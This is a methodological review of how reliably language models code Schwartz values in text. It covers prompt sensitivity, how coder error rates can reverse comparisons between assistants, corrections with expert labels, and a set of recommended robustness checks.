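Agreement across the eight settings was higher for both Qwen and Llama than agreement among the six experts. This doesn't make the models better coders, because a model may repeat the same reading of an interview in every setting, including its mistakes, whereas each expert brings a separate reading.

The prompts also differed in more than wording, so the low alphas don't measure the effect of wording alone. The profile gives the model new information. If it mentions that an interviewee recently lost a job, for example, a switch to Security may be reasonable. Starting from 58 values changes the procedure, and splitting the interview changes how much the model reads at once. The models ran at their recommended temperatures, and the researchers report no repeat runs of identical prompts, which would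 show how much of the variation was random. Rewording alone might well have produced higher agreement.

The paper also reports that F1 varied widely within each model, with standard deviations of 25 to 27 points. It attributes this to the prompts, but much of the spread probably comes from differences between interviews. F1 averaged over the four models ranged only from 41.3 to 49.0 across the eight settings, and with three predicted and three correct values, the F1 for a single interview can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100.

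The last column of the table shows how closely model uncertainty about each value tracked expert uncertainty. It gives the correlation, across values, between how much a model's codes varied across settings and how much the experts' codes varied. The correlations are positive but moderate. Part of them may be automatic, since a value that neither the model nor the experts ever choose has no variation in either set of codes.

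The amount of variation alone is a poor basis for comparing models with experts. DeepSeek's typical variation per value was almost identical to the experts' (0.254 and 0.252), but the values it chose were far from theirs. Its variation also had the lowest correlation with the experts' disagreement of the four models, and mostly did not occur where the experts disagreed.

All four models assigned Security much more often than the experts did. The researchers suggest that the models may have detected something the experts missed, or that training has biased them towards this value. The interview questions may also have contributed, since people who talk about their anxieties often mention safety and money. Because a shared bias could also make the models agree, their agreement is not evidence that they were right.

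### Disagreement among 1,079 people

People rating social media posts disagree about values, as do experts coding long interviews. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter). Each of 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts for Schwartz's 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6, after brief training and a test of whether they understood the values.

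The average rank correlation between two people's rankings of the 19 values in the same post was 0.201, compared with 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o without worked examples. The people who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!", for example, all saw concern for all people and none saw Tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed Humility.

Epstein and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.201 makes the agreement look worse than it was. If two people each give a 1 to a single value and a 0 to the rest, but choose different values, they agree on 17 of 19 ratings and still get a slightly negative correlation. If both rate every value 0, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post is left out of the average. The distance between ratings is easier to interpret. On average, one person's rating was 1.11 points from the mean of the others,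 and this distance ranged from 0.41 for personal security to 1.62 for caring.

Some of the disagreement came from the method. Raters started with broad groups of values and opened only the groups they thought were present, so one early decision could change several ratings. Some of it was also systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including Achievement and both kinds of Security, how strongly raters held a value themselves helped predict how strongly they saw it in posts. The trained coders of the nine-language corpus showed only weak signs of this.

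The researchers could also predict individual differences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on posts that people had rated similarly, and its ratings correlated with those of individual raters at 0.294. When they adjusted its ratings using each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, the correlation rose to 0.334. Careless clicking would not be predictable, so at least some people must have consistently different views of what a value looks like.

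Variation across reworded prompts can't replace disagreement among a panel of human coders. People may disagree because they understand Humility differently, which can be worth knowing, but rewording a prompt doesn't add another person's understanding.

### Measurement error or ambiguous texts?

Liu regards variation across prompts as measurement error. On this view, a prompt is a measuring instrument, and it is faulty if rewording it without changing its meaning changes the results. If a coder finds more Security in the same texts under one of two equivalent prompts, the difference can't come from the texts.

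Nakamura and colleagues offer a different explanation. They gave 13 models and three human coders the same codebooks for their 14 political science tasks, and found that the models disagreed mostly on the texts that also divided people. To measure this, they used

$$G_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of models that answer "yes" for text $i$. The result is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly, and a split of 11 to 2 gives 0.26. In the seven studies where people agreed best, the average was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for the others. In the remaining seven studies, it was 0.085 and 0.239.

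These figures compare models, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they varied the prompts. For most models, small prompt changes altered the codes significantly more often on texts that people disagreed about. So at least part of the instability reflects how hard a text is to code.

This explanation fits replies like the one about turning down a promotion ("your father needs you, and he has always relied on the family"). Benevolence, Tradition and Security are all arguable labels for it, so a slight change of emphasis in the prompt could change the answer. A reply containing only "Use wider margins on your CV" should get "none" under any sensible wording.

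The two explanations are compatible. Ambiguity can explain which texts are coded differently under different prompts, while the wording determines which code each text receives. Suppose 30 of 100 replies could reasonably count as either Benevolence or Security. The coder chooses Security for 10 of them under one prompt and for 25 under an equivalent prompt. Each code may be defensible, but the change in wording has raised the Security count by 15, so the count still contains measurement error.

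Ambiguity also doesn't explain all of the instability. In the experiment that gave humans and models the same prompt changes, reordering the labels clearly affected the models' answers but had little effect on people's. Models also make some errors on texts that people find clear. In the Russian study, the models still confused the values they commonly mixed up, even on texts where both human coders had chosen the reference value.

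Sometimes the ambiguity comes from the codebook, and researchers can reduce it by revising the text. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one concept, references to an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. With the new codebook, several recent models agreed with the coders almost as well as the coders agreed with each other, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

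For the reply about the father, a rule that need outweighs custom would probably have a similar effect. But higher agreement doesn't prove that the rule captures the concept better. Telling coders to answer "no" whenever they are unsure would also make them agree more, but they would miss real cases.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to values. The human coders were the paper's three authors, who had no training or practice on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so trained coders might have disagreed less. Also, none of the 14 concepts was one of Schwartz's values. The closest was probably moral rhetoric, with a human alpha of 0.46. The interview study does concern values, but it compares uncertainty value by value, and 12 interviews are too few to show whether unstable codes are concentrated in the texts experts disagree about. A direct test would need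 several people, and a model given several equivalent prompts, to code the same large set of replies.

### Does strict scoring create the instability?

The scoring method may also make a model look unstable when its judgement hasn't changed. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks of questions with known answers, using 12 prompt templates for each. They compared conventional automatic scoring with scoring by a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

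On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompt templates was 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 with the model judge. The model judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. But on mathematics problems, where conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. These findings support the claim that crude scoring had caused much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

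Some of the variation between templates remained when people checked the answers. They checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either correct every time or wrong every time. For the other 27%, it was correct under some templates and wrong under others.

A version of the scoring problem also occurs in value coding. If a coder writes "Benevolence (caring)" and the program accepts only "Benevolence", the program may record a change of code when only the wording has changed. Invalid answers in Barrie and colleagues' survey task had much the same effect. But once every answer is a valid label, a switch from Benevolence to Security is a change in the code itself.

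A model judge is also less suitable for values than for science questions. If the coder answers "kindness", the judge has to classify that as Benevolence or, for kindness to strangers, Universalism. This is itself value coding, and the judge may have the same biases as the coder. Restricting the coder to a fixed list of labels avoids the problem.

Scoring can also be too strict about texts that express several values. If a coder ranks Benevolence first and Security second for the reply about the father, and a reworded prompt reverses the order, a study that keeps only the first value records a complete change, even though the coder chose the same two values both times. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Qwen's F1 was 56.6, close to the experts' 58.2, when the order of the three values didn't count. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, Qwen scored 37.1 and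 the experts scored 52.0.

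## When a changed prompt changes the study's conclusion

A new prompt can change many codes without affecting a study's conclusion, or change a few and overturn it. Suppose a study compares how often two AI assistants, X and Y, express Benevolence. A new prompt could have any of these effects:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A code | One of Y's replies moves from Benevolence to Security |
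| A prevalence | The share of Y's replies coded as Benevolence rises from 26% to 34% |
| A ranking | Y now appears to express Benevolence more often than X |
| A hypothesis test | The difference between X and Y is statistically significant under only one of the prompts |

Changes in codes can cancel out and leave the prevalence the same. If the prevalence rises by five points for both assistants, their ranking stays the same. A hypothesis test calculates the probability, called the p-value, of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistants didn't really differ. Researchers usually call the difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The ranking of X and Y can therefore change even when the difference between them isn't significant, and the difference can also become significant while the same assistant stays ahead.

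### How coding errors reverse a ranking

The prevalence that a study reports depends on two properties of the coder. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of replies expressing the value that the coder finds, and is unrelated to definition sensitivity. Specificity is the share of replies *not* expressing the value that the coder correctly leaves without the code. If $p$ is the true prevalence, then on average

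$$\text{observed prevalence} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term counts the correct codes and the second counts the false ones. In this invented comparison, sensitivity is 0.90 for both assistants:

| Assistant | True prevalence | Observed, specificity 0.95 for both | Observed, specificity 0.85 for Y only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
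| Y | 25% | 26.25% | 33.75% |

If the coder has the same sensitivity and specificity for both assistants, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here that is 5 × 0.85 = 4.25 points, so X stays ahead. Equal error rates shrink the difference but can't reverse it unless the coder is worse than guessing.

Coding errors can change the result of a hypothesis test. With 800 replies from each assistant, the true rates would give a p-value of about 0.025 and the observed rates about 0.059, so a study using a 0.05 threshold would miss a real difference.

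Error rates that differ between the assistants can distort the comparison much more. When specificity falls to 0.85 for Y alone, the coder adds false codes to another 7.5% of Y's replies, which is enough to reverse X's 4.25-point lead. A fall to about 0.89 would make the two assistants look equal. Sensitivity would have to fall further to have the same effect, from 0.90 to about 0.76 for X alone. Specificity matters more here because most replies don't express Benevolence, so even a small rate of false codes applies to a large number of replies.

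More data doesn't help with this problem. With 800 replies from each assistant, Y's false lead would not be significant (p-value about 0.16). With 2,000 from each, it would be significant (about 0.03), and the wrong ranking would seem better supported.

A coder's specificity could easily differ between assistants. Suppose Y, unlike X, ends many replies with "Take care of yourself", even when the user asked about CV margins. A prompt that asks for every value present may lead the coder to record Benevolence in these replies, while one that asks for the main reason behind the advice probably won't. Switching between these prompts would change Y's Benevolence total much more than X's.

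Coding errors can also distort comparisons between values, because the coder's sensitivity and specificity differ from value to value. Even a claim about a single assistant, such as that X expresses Benevolence more often than Tradition, therefore depends on the coder's error rates for both values. In the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues, for example, the models' codes made openness to change look more common than it was.

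### Wrong conclusions in political and social research

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's codes lead to a different conclusion than human codes do. "Hacking" in the title means reaching a wrong conclusion because of how a researcher set up the model. The researchers repeated 37 coding tasks from published research, including political ideology, hate speech, politeness and humour. None of the tasks uses Schwartz's values.

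The study covered 18 models, ranging from versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each task had five to seven prompts, which were taken from earlier studies, written from the original coding guidelines, or paraphrased. Pairing each model with each prompt gave 90 to 126 configurations per task. The models ran at temperature 0 and produced 13 million codes.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One, for example, was whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human codes and again with the codes from each configuration. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong in three cases:

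- The model's codes gave a significant difference and the human codes did not (a false positive, or Type I error).
- The human codes gave a significant difference and the model's codes did not (a missed difference, or Type II error).
- Both gave a significant difference, but in opposite directions (a sign error, or Type S error).

Even when GPT-4o's codes led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average (a Type M error).

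### Deliberate selection and ordinary error

A researcher who wants a particular result can try configurations until one produces it. Baumann and colleagues found that when the human codes showed no significant difference, at least one configuration produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. When the human codes did show a difference, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible in 69.7% of cases.

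The 94.4% figure does not mean that a typical configuration is wrong 94.4% of the time. If a researcher made 90 independent attempts, each with the conventional 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive about 99% of the time. Real configurations are not independent, but trying many of them still makes a false positive likely, even if each one is fairly good. The figure also includes changes to the model, not only the prompt, so it overstates what rewording alone could do.

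An honest researcher who chooses one reasonable configuration without looking at the results may still reach a wrong conclusion. The table gives the probability of this for the smallest Llama model and GPT-4o, with random labels for comparison.

| Error | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, when there is no difference | 25.8 | 26.3 | 8.0 |
| Missed difference, when there is one | 59.1 | 31.7 | 93.0 |
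| Reversed difference, when there is one | 15.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Overall risk | 50.3 | 31.2 | 52.6 |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three rows above it because it gives equal weight to cases with and without a difference. It ranged from 31% to 50% across the 18 models. GPT-4o missed and reversed far fewer differences than the small model but produced as many false positives. Random labels produced few false positives because they rarely differ systematically between groups. The models' errors evidently differed systematically between groups, as in the example of X and Y.

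This is also why high accuracy did not guarantee the right conclusion. On one task about schoolchildren's essays, some configurations had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. F1 averages over all the texts, so it doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one of the groups.

Researchers can raise the risk of a false positive without meaning to, often by trying a few prompts and keeping the one whose results look most sensible. If three configurations each had GPT-4o's false positive rate and erred independently, at least one would produce a false positive 60% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because prompts for the same model tend to share errors. Researchers can avoid the added risk by choosing the configuration before seeing the results, as in preregistration.

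Prompts mattered less than these risks might suggest. In Baumann and colleagues' regression of what predicted wrong conclusions, the prompt's level of detail and whether it contained worked examples together accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. But the regression explained only 15% of all the variation, and it also included F1, which a good prompt can improve. The task mattered much more, with the risk of a wrong conclusion as low as 5% for humour and above 65% for some ideology and framing tasks. Value coding is probably closer to ideology than to humour, though this is a guess.

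The exact rates are less certain than the general problem. The researchers counted a result as "no difference" when the human codes gave a p-value above 0.05, so some of the false positives may be real differences that the human codes narrowly missed. False positives were most common near that threshold, at close to 70%, but remained frequent far from it. The researchers also removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than ordinary coding, but models newer than GPT-4o may well make fewer errors.

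### Moral advice scored by GPT-4o

Studies of AI assistants' values often have to use another model to code the assistants' replies. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* to test whether a model's answers to psychological questionnaires predict its behaviour. For morality, they compared 16 models' scores on a moral foundations questionnaire with the advice those models gave on 227 dilemmas.

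GPT-4o received each dilemma, the advice and one possible action, such as keeping a secret because the boss wants it kept. It wrote a short explanation, then answered "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" to whether the advice favoured the action. A model's score for authority, for example, was the share of authority dilemmas in which its advice favoured an action that respects authority or opposed one that doesn't.

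The researchers varied the wording only in the questionnaires, where they rephrased the questions, reversed the answer options and replaced a colon with a question mark. They report only one version of GPT-4o's scoring prompt. To check the scoring, two of them coded 100 pieces of advice by hand, and GPT-4o's code matched the human code for 88%. Most of the disagreements involved ambiguous advice.

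That is good agreement, but the models' scores were close together. On fairness, they ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, a difference of about five of the 43 fairness dilemmas. A 12% error rate would also affect about five. The ranking would mostly stay the same if GPT-4o made the same kinds of error equally often for every model, but errors concentrated in a few models could account for much of the spread.

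Ambiguous advice could plausibly cause unequal errors, because some models hedge more than others. Under the scoring formula, an "ambiguous" answer counts the same as advice against the value, so a model that hedges a lot gets low scores on every foundation. The prompt also included an instruction for GPT-4o to try to pick a clear "yes" or "no". Removing it would probably lower the scores of the models that hedge most, and might change the ranking.

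Some of the definitions in this study are outside the scoring prompt. In one dilemma, a gentle family dog has seriously injured a child, and the owner must decide whether to put it down. The dataset treats sparing the dog as contrary to care, presumably because other people could get hurt. But under one of the questionnaire's care items, hurting a defenceless animal is wrong. A researcher who took that view could score the same advice the other way, even if GPT-4o's answer didn't change.

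Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't predict behaviour, because the correlations between the two were negative or only weakly positive. Random coding errors scramble a ranking and pull correlations towards zero, so for morality they would make this conclusion easier to reach. But the broader conclusion is also supported by two measures that didn't use a model as the coder. The researchers measured sexism by counting words in reference letters and racism by comparing recommended neighbourhoods, and both measures correlated negatively with the questionnaires.

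### Values in Claude's conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic coded the values in 308,210 conversations between users and the company's AI assistant, Claude. They gave the coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no list of values. It described each value in one to four words of its own, which produced 3,307 different labels for the assistant's values.

The study reports one alternative to its main prompt. The main prompt covered values that the assistant expressed or demonstrated, including through its choices and framing. The alternative covered only values that the assistant stated explicitly, and excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism unless the assistant particularly emphasised them. The study doesn't report any paraphrases of either prompt, so it gives no measure of how much rewording alone changes the results.

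The alternative prompt changed the results a great deal. Under the main prompt, the most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Under the alternative, ethical and intellectual values were much more prominent, though still rare, with intellectual honesty at 2.6% and harm prevention at 0.9%. In a published example where the assistant shortens product titles for a website, the main prompt produced helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, while the alternative produced no values.

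The two prompts give the coder different questions, so this difference is not evidence that the coder is unstable. A statement such as "Claude's most common value is helpfulness" is therefore incomplete without the definition used. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out the helpfulness that people expect of any assistant, but kept it because such values make up so much of what the assistant expresses.

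The choice of prompt also affects the study's comparison between Claude and its users. To protect privacy, the study counted only values that users stated explicitly, but it counted both stated and implied values for Claude. The paper acknowledges that this helps explain why 54.9% of conversations had no recorded user values, while only 1.4% had none for Claude. The study also found that a few service values dominate for Claude while users' values are more varied, which the paper attributes to Claude's steady role as an assistant. The different prompts could explain part of this difference too. It would be fairer to compare users' values with only the values Claude stated explicitly.

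Comparisons between Claude models are safer because the prompt was the same. The coder found helpfulness in 24.0% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10.5% with Claude 3 Opus. If the true prevalence were about 20% for all three, the gap between the two Sonnet models could arise if the coder's specificity differed by about two points between them. The gap between 3.5 Sonnet and Opus would require a difference of about 17 points, so coding error is a much less likely explanation. With around 300,000 conversations for each Sonnet model, even the small gap would easily be statistically significant, but that would not rule out this kind of coding error.

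The larger gap may still come from what people used the models for. Opus conversations, for example, included more academic and creative writing. The mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of all its conversations, compared with 3.0% for 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for 3.7 Sonnet. In creative writing, however, the rate was lower for Opus (7.9%) than for 3.7 Sonnet (10.5%) or the main sample (9.4%), which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet.

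Human reviewers approved the coder's list of Claude's values in 98.8% of 80 conversations. They considered which values they would have chosen, and checked whether the coder's answers covered these and whether its reasoning made sense. The approval rate supports the claim that the lists are reasonable readings, but it doesn't measure the coder's sensitivity or specificity for any particular value. A value present in 6% of conversations would appear in only about five of the 80. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between the reviewers, and they note that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own conversations.

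### Correcting an estimate with expert labels

A researcher who has expert labels for a random sample of the texts can estimate the coder's average error and subtract it. In the simplest version, the corrected prevalence is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in E}\left(y_i-\hat{y}_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's code for text $i$ (1 if the value is present and 0 if not), $y_i$ is the expert label, $N$ is the number of texts, and $E$ is the random sample of $n$ texts that experts coded. The first term is the prevalence in the model's codes, and the second is the average correction.

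Return to assistants X and Y, with the lower specificity for Y. Suppose each has 2,000 replies and experts code a random 400 from each. If the samples match the true rates exactly, the correction works like this:

| Assistant | Model's codes, all replies | Model's codes, sample | Expert labels, sample | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Y | 33.75% | 33.75% | 25% | 25% |

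The correction restores the right order. It needs expert labels for both assistants, because labels for X's replies alone would give no information about the false codes in Y's.

The expert labels alone would also have given 30% and 25%, so the benefit of using the model is precision. With 400 expert labels each for X and Y, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.11. Adding the model's codes for all 4,000 replies lowers it to about 0.04. The model's codes can be biased and still add precision, but their errors have to vary less than the value itself does.

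Rare values often don't meet that condition. Suppose only 2% of replies express Hedonism and the coder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The coder would wrongly assign Hedonism to nearly 5% of replies, more than twice the share that express it. The size of the correction would then depend heavily on which false codes were in the sample, and the simple formula would give a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone.

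Egami and colleagues extended this approach to regression in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), calling their method design-based supervised learning. Researchers can make some texts more likely than others to be coded by experts, as long as they know each text's chance of selection and none is zero. The method then gives more weight to corrections from texts that were less likely to be selected. In tests on 18 tasks, it had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It requires accurate expert labels and a collection of texts that is complete from the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science* the same year.

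Baumann and colleagues tested how such corrections affect a study's conclusions. When they combined expert labels with a model's codes without any correction, false positives occurred in 30–38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced them. Confidence-driven inference, which also learns how much weight to give the model's codes, brought them down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 expert labels. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, with the miss rate rising by up to 60 percentage points.

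On average, expert labels alone did best. With 1,000 of them, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. Expert labels did well partly because the datasets were small. They had at most about 10,000 texts, so 1,000 labels often covered a large share of the texts. In a collection of 300,000 conversations, 1,000 labels could be too few to detect a small but real difference, and a good model coder would help more.

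### Why the correction can't choose a definition

Correcting the model's codes with expert labels moves the estimated prevalence towards what the experts would have found if they had coded every text. If two prompts produce different codes, correcting both with the same expert labels should lead to about the same prevalence, though one estimate may be more precise. The correction removes much of the effect of the prompt's wording but not the effect of the definition, because the experts' labels also depend on a codebook.

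Take the two definitions of Benevolence from the reply about the promotion. One counts any appeal to the welfare of someone close, and the other requires care that is freely given and not a duty. Suppose X often tells users that their family relies on them, while Y more often asks what they would like to do for their family. The experts might then find these rates:

| Definition the experts use | X | Y |
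|---|---|---|
| Welfare of someone close | 30% | 25% |
| Freely given care for someone close | 15% | 20% |

Even if a researcher corrected all the model's coding errors, X would rank first under the broader definition and Y under the narrower one, and each ranking would be correct for its definition. More expert labels would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the two estimates closer together. The researcher has to choose the definition that fits the study's question or report both results.

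## Which robustness checks a study should report

A reader who sees one set of value codes can't tell whether another reasonable prompt would have led to a different conclusion, so the researcher has to try some alternatives and report the results. Several guides explain how to do this for text coding in general. None is about values, so their advice applies here by analogy, and some of the checks below go beyond their recommendations.

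### What the published guides ask for

Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, described a field without common standards. He advised researchers to paraphrase the prompt several times, run the versions on part of the data and compare the codes with Krippendorff's alpha, but he didn't specify a number of paraphrases or a minimum alpha. The Prompt Stability Score, which he later helped develop, automates this comparison. He also required every study to have human labels for at least 20 to 30 texts per category, and said researchers may not use those labels to improve the prompt.

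Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024; last revised April 2026), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, put more emphasis on the codebook. In SILICON, their workflow for management research, three research assistants code a sample, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines until they agree on a new sample at the first attempt. The researcher then compares prompts and models against the assistants' labels. In six tasks, the refined guidelines raised GPT-4o's kappa with these labels by 0.1 to 0.5 compared with guidelines adapted from earlier research. This comparison favours the refined guidelines, because the assistants who wrote them also supplied the labels.

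The style of the prompt mattered less. Cheng and colleagues varied the prompt for sorting business proposals by adding an expert role or a reasoning instruction, and by moving the guidelines between the system message and the user message. GPT-4o's kappa stayed between 0.58 and 0.61, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed protocol. For tasks with one label per text, it recommends three to five paraphrases, 20 runs of each, and two models from different families. Its checklist also includes random label order, flip rates, a log of every setting, and a fixed set of texts to recode whenever the model changes.

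They support the protocol with tests in which models chose the better of two business descriptions. Rewording the question while keeping its meaning shifted the answers by up to 28 percentage points. Asking for an environmental activist's view instead of the founder's shifted them by 85 points. Every test used the same pair of descriptions, so the results show how far a prompt can sway one decision but don't measure how many texts in a collection would be coded differently.

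*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, April 2026) provides instructions with code in Python and R. Fang and colleagues warn against choosing the best of several prompts and then reporting its score on the same texts. That score will be too high on average, because the prompt probably came first partly by chance. Suppose nine prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and a researcher tests them on 200 texts. If their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 84%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, so the inflation would be smaller. To avoid this bias, Fang and colleagues divide the expert labels into three parts: 10–20% for writing prompts, 40–60% for choosing one, and 20–30% for measuring its accuracy.

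### Where the guides differ

| Guide | Prompts | Human labels | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg | "Several" paraphrases | At least 20–30 texts per category | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | Three styles: basic, with a role, with reasoning | 100–200 texts, three trained annotators | Kappa of at least 0.5 with human labels |
| Camuffo and colleagues | Three to five paraphrases | 5–10% of the collection, if the codes enter a regression | Kappa below 0.4 between prompts or models requires human review or a new design |
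| Fang and colleagues | No fixed number | A balanced set kept apart from prompt writing, no fixed size | The researcher sets one in advance and justifies it |

The rules for how many texts humans should label lead to very different numbers. With ten values, Törnberg's rule requires 200 to 300 labels if the sample is balanced. If only 2% of replies express Hedonism, a random sample needs 1,000 to 1,500 replies to contain 20 to 30 that do. The percentage rule of Camuffo and colleagues gives 25 to 50 labels for a collection of 500 texts and 15,000 to 30,000 for a collection of 300,000. The precision of an accuracy estimate depends mostly on the number of labelled texts rather than their share of the collection, so a percentage rule gives too few labels in a small study and probably more than necessary in a large one.

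A researcher who combines the guides, keeping 20 texts for each of ten values in the final 20–30% of the labels, would need about 670 to 1,000 labels altogether. A balanced set also overrepresents rare values, so using it to correct a prevalence estimate requires weighting the labels.

The kappa threshold of 0.4 applies to agreement between prompts or models, and the threshold of 0.5 applies to agreement with people, so meeting one doesn't mean meeting the other. Cheng and colleagues chose 0.5 partly because models above it nearly always agreed with the trained annotators at least as closely as with less trained ones. This is some evidence that the threshold works for their management tasks, but it doesn't show how much error is acceptable when comparing values.

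High agreement may be hard to reach when a text can express several values. In the three SILICON tasks that allowed several labels per text, the best of seven models had kappas of 0.55, 0.43 and 0.37. Newer models may do better.

The guides also differ on when a study needs human labels. Törnberg requires them for every publication, while Camuffo and colleagues consider formal validation optional for descriptive studies. An estimate of how common each value is would count as descriptive, but coding errors affect it directly. Törnberg's rule is therefore safer for value coding.

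Camuffo and colleagues also advise against using models for concepts of contested validity, where disagreement between experts is meaningful. Applied strictly, this advice would exclude much value coding, since experts often disagree about which values a text expresses. Cheng and colleagues similarly say their workflow may not suit studies of differing interpretations. A less drastic option is to narrow the question with boundary rules and report the experts' codes separately where they still disagree.

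### Ten checks

The table lists checks from the guides and others that follow from the experiments on definitions, labels, scales and examples. Each check changes only what is listed in its row.

| Check | What to vary | What to report | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival definition | Use another defensible definition | Flip rate, direction of the flips, and the main result under each definition | The conclusion holds for only one definition |
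| Paraphrase | Reword the definition but keep its rule | Flip rate for each paraphrase | The codes depend on wording, or the paraphrase changed the rule |
| Neutral labels | Replace the value names with "Value 1" and so on throughout the prompt | Flip rate, and accuracy with both sets of labels | The coder relies on the names for something the definitions leave out |
| Label order | Reverse or shuffle the list | Flip rate, and each value's share under each order | A value's position affects how often the coder finds it |
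| Answer format or scale | Allow one value or several, or change the range of the ratings | Each value's share, the distribution of ratings and any cut-off | The counts aren't comparable with those from another format |
| Worked examples | Remove them, or use others that follow the same rules | Flip rate, and each value's share | The examples add a rule that the codebook doesn't state, or make some labels seem more common |
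| Reasoning | Switch it on or off | Flip rate, accuracy and each value's share | The coder is stricter or more lenient in one setting |
| Repeat run | Nothing | Flip rate between identical runs | Randomness explains part of the other flip rates |
| Second model | Use a model from another developer | Main result and accuracy for both models | The result may be specific to one model |
| Expert labels | Have experts code a random sample with the same codebook | Agreement between experts, and the model's sensitivity and specificity | The codes miss the concept, or errors differ between groups |

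All four guides call for human labels, at least in some studies. Törnberg and Camuffo and colleagues also call for paraphrases and repeat runs. Only Camuffo and colleagues require a check of label order, and the comparison with and without reasoning comes from SILICON. Several guides recommend a second model. None of the four requires a test with a rival definition, with neutral labels or without the worked examples. Experiments such as Halterman and Keith's tests with changed labels support adding these three checks, and the support for varying the scale comes mainly from the work of Jo and colleagues.

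A low flip rate under a rival definition can also be a bad sign if the two definitions clearly require different codes for many of the replies.

Researchers should do the repeat run at the temperature they use for the study. Camuffo and colleagues repeat prompts at a temperature of about 1 to expose randomness. Doing the same would overstate the variation in a study that codes at 0, although some variation can remain even at that temperature. In their test, GPT-4o's probability of choosing one of the two business descriptions ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 identical requests, and they report that the range persisted at temperature 0.

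### A design for 500 texts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether assistant X or assistant Y appeals to Benevolence more often, and randomly samples 250 replies by each from a larger collection. The coder rates all ten values in one answer, which counts here as one code. The researcher counts Benevolence as present if its rating is at or above the midpoint of the scale.

| Element | Main prompt | Alternatives |
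|---|---|---|
| Definition | Welfare of someone close | Freely given care for someone close |
| Wording | Original | Two paraphrases |
| Label order | Around Schwartz's circle | Reversed; shuffled |
| Scale | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| Worked examples | Included | Removed |
| Reasoning | Off | On |

Changing one element at a time takes nine prompts (the main one and eight alternatives), so the study needs 9 × 500 = 4,500 codes. Testing every combination takes 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 prompts and 72,000 codes. In either design, the worked examples need new codes wherever the rival definition changes the correct answer.

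Changing one prompt element at a time can't show what happens when two elements change together. In Çelebi and Penczynski's tests, for example, worked examples and full definitions partly substituted for each other. A researcher who started from the complete prompt and removed one element at a time could have concluded that neither mattered much.

A researcher who suspects that two elements interact can test that pair by adding one prompt, which requires another 500 codes. If the elements are the definition and the examples, for example, the nine prompts already include the main prompt, the one with the rival definition and the one without examples, so the added prompt would combine both changes.

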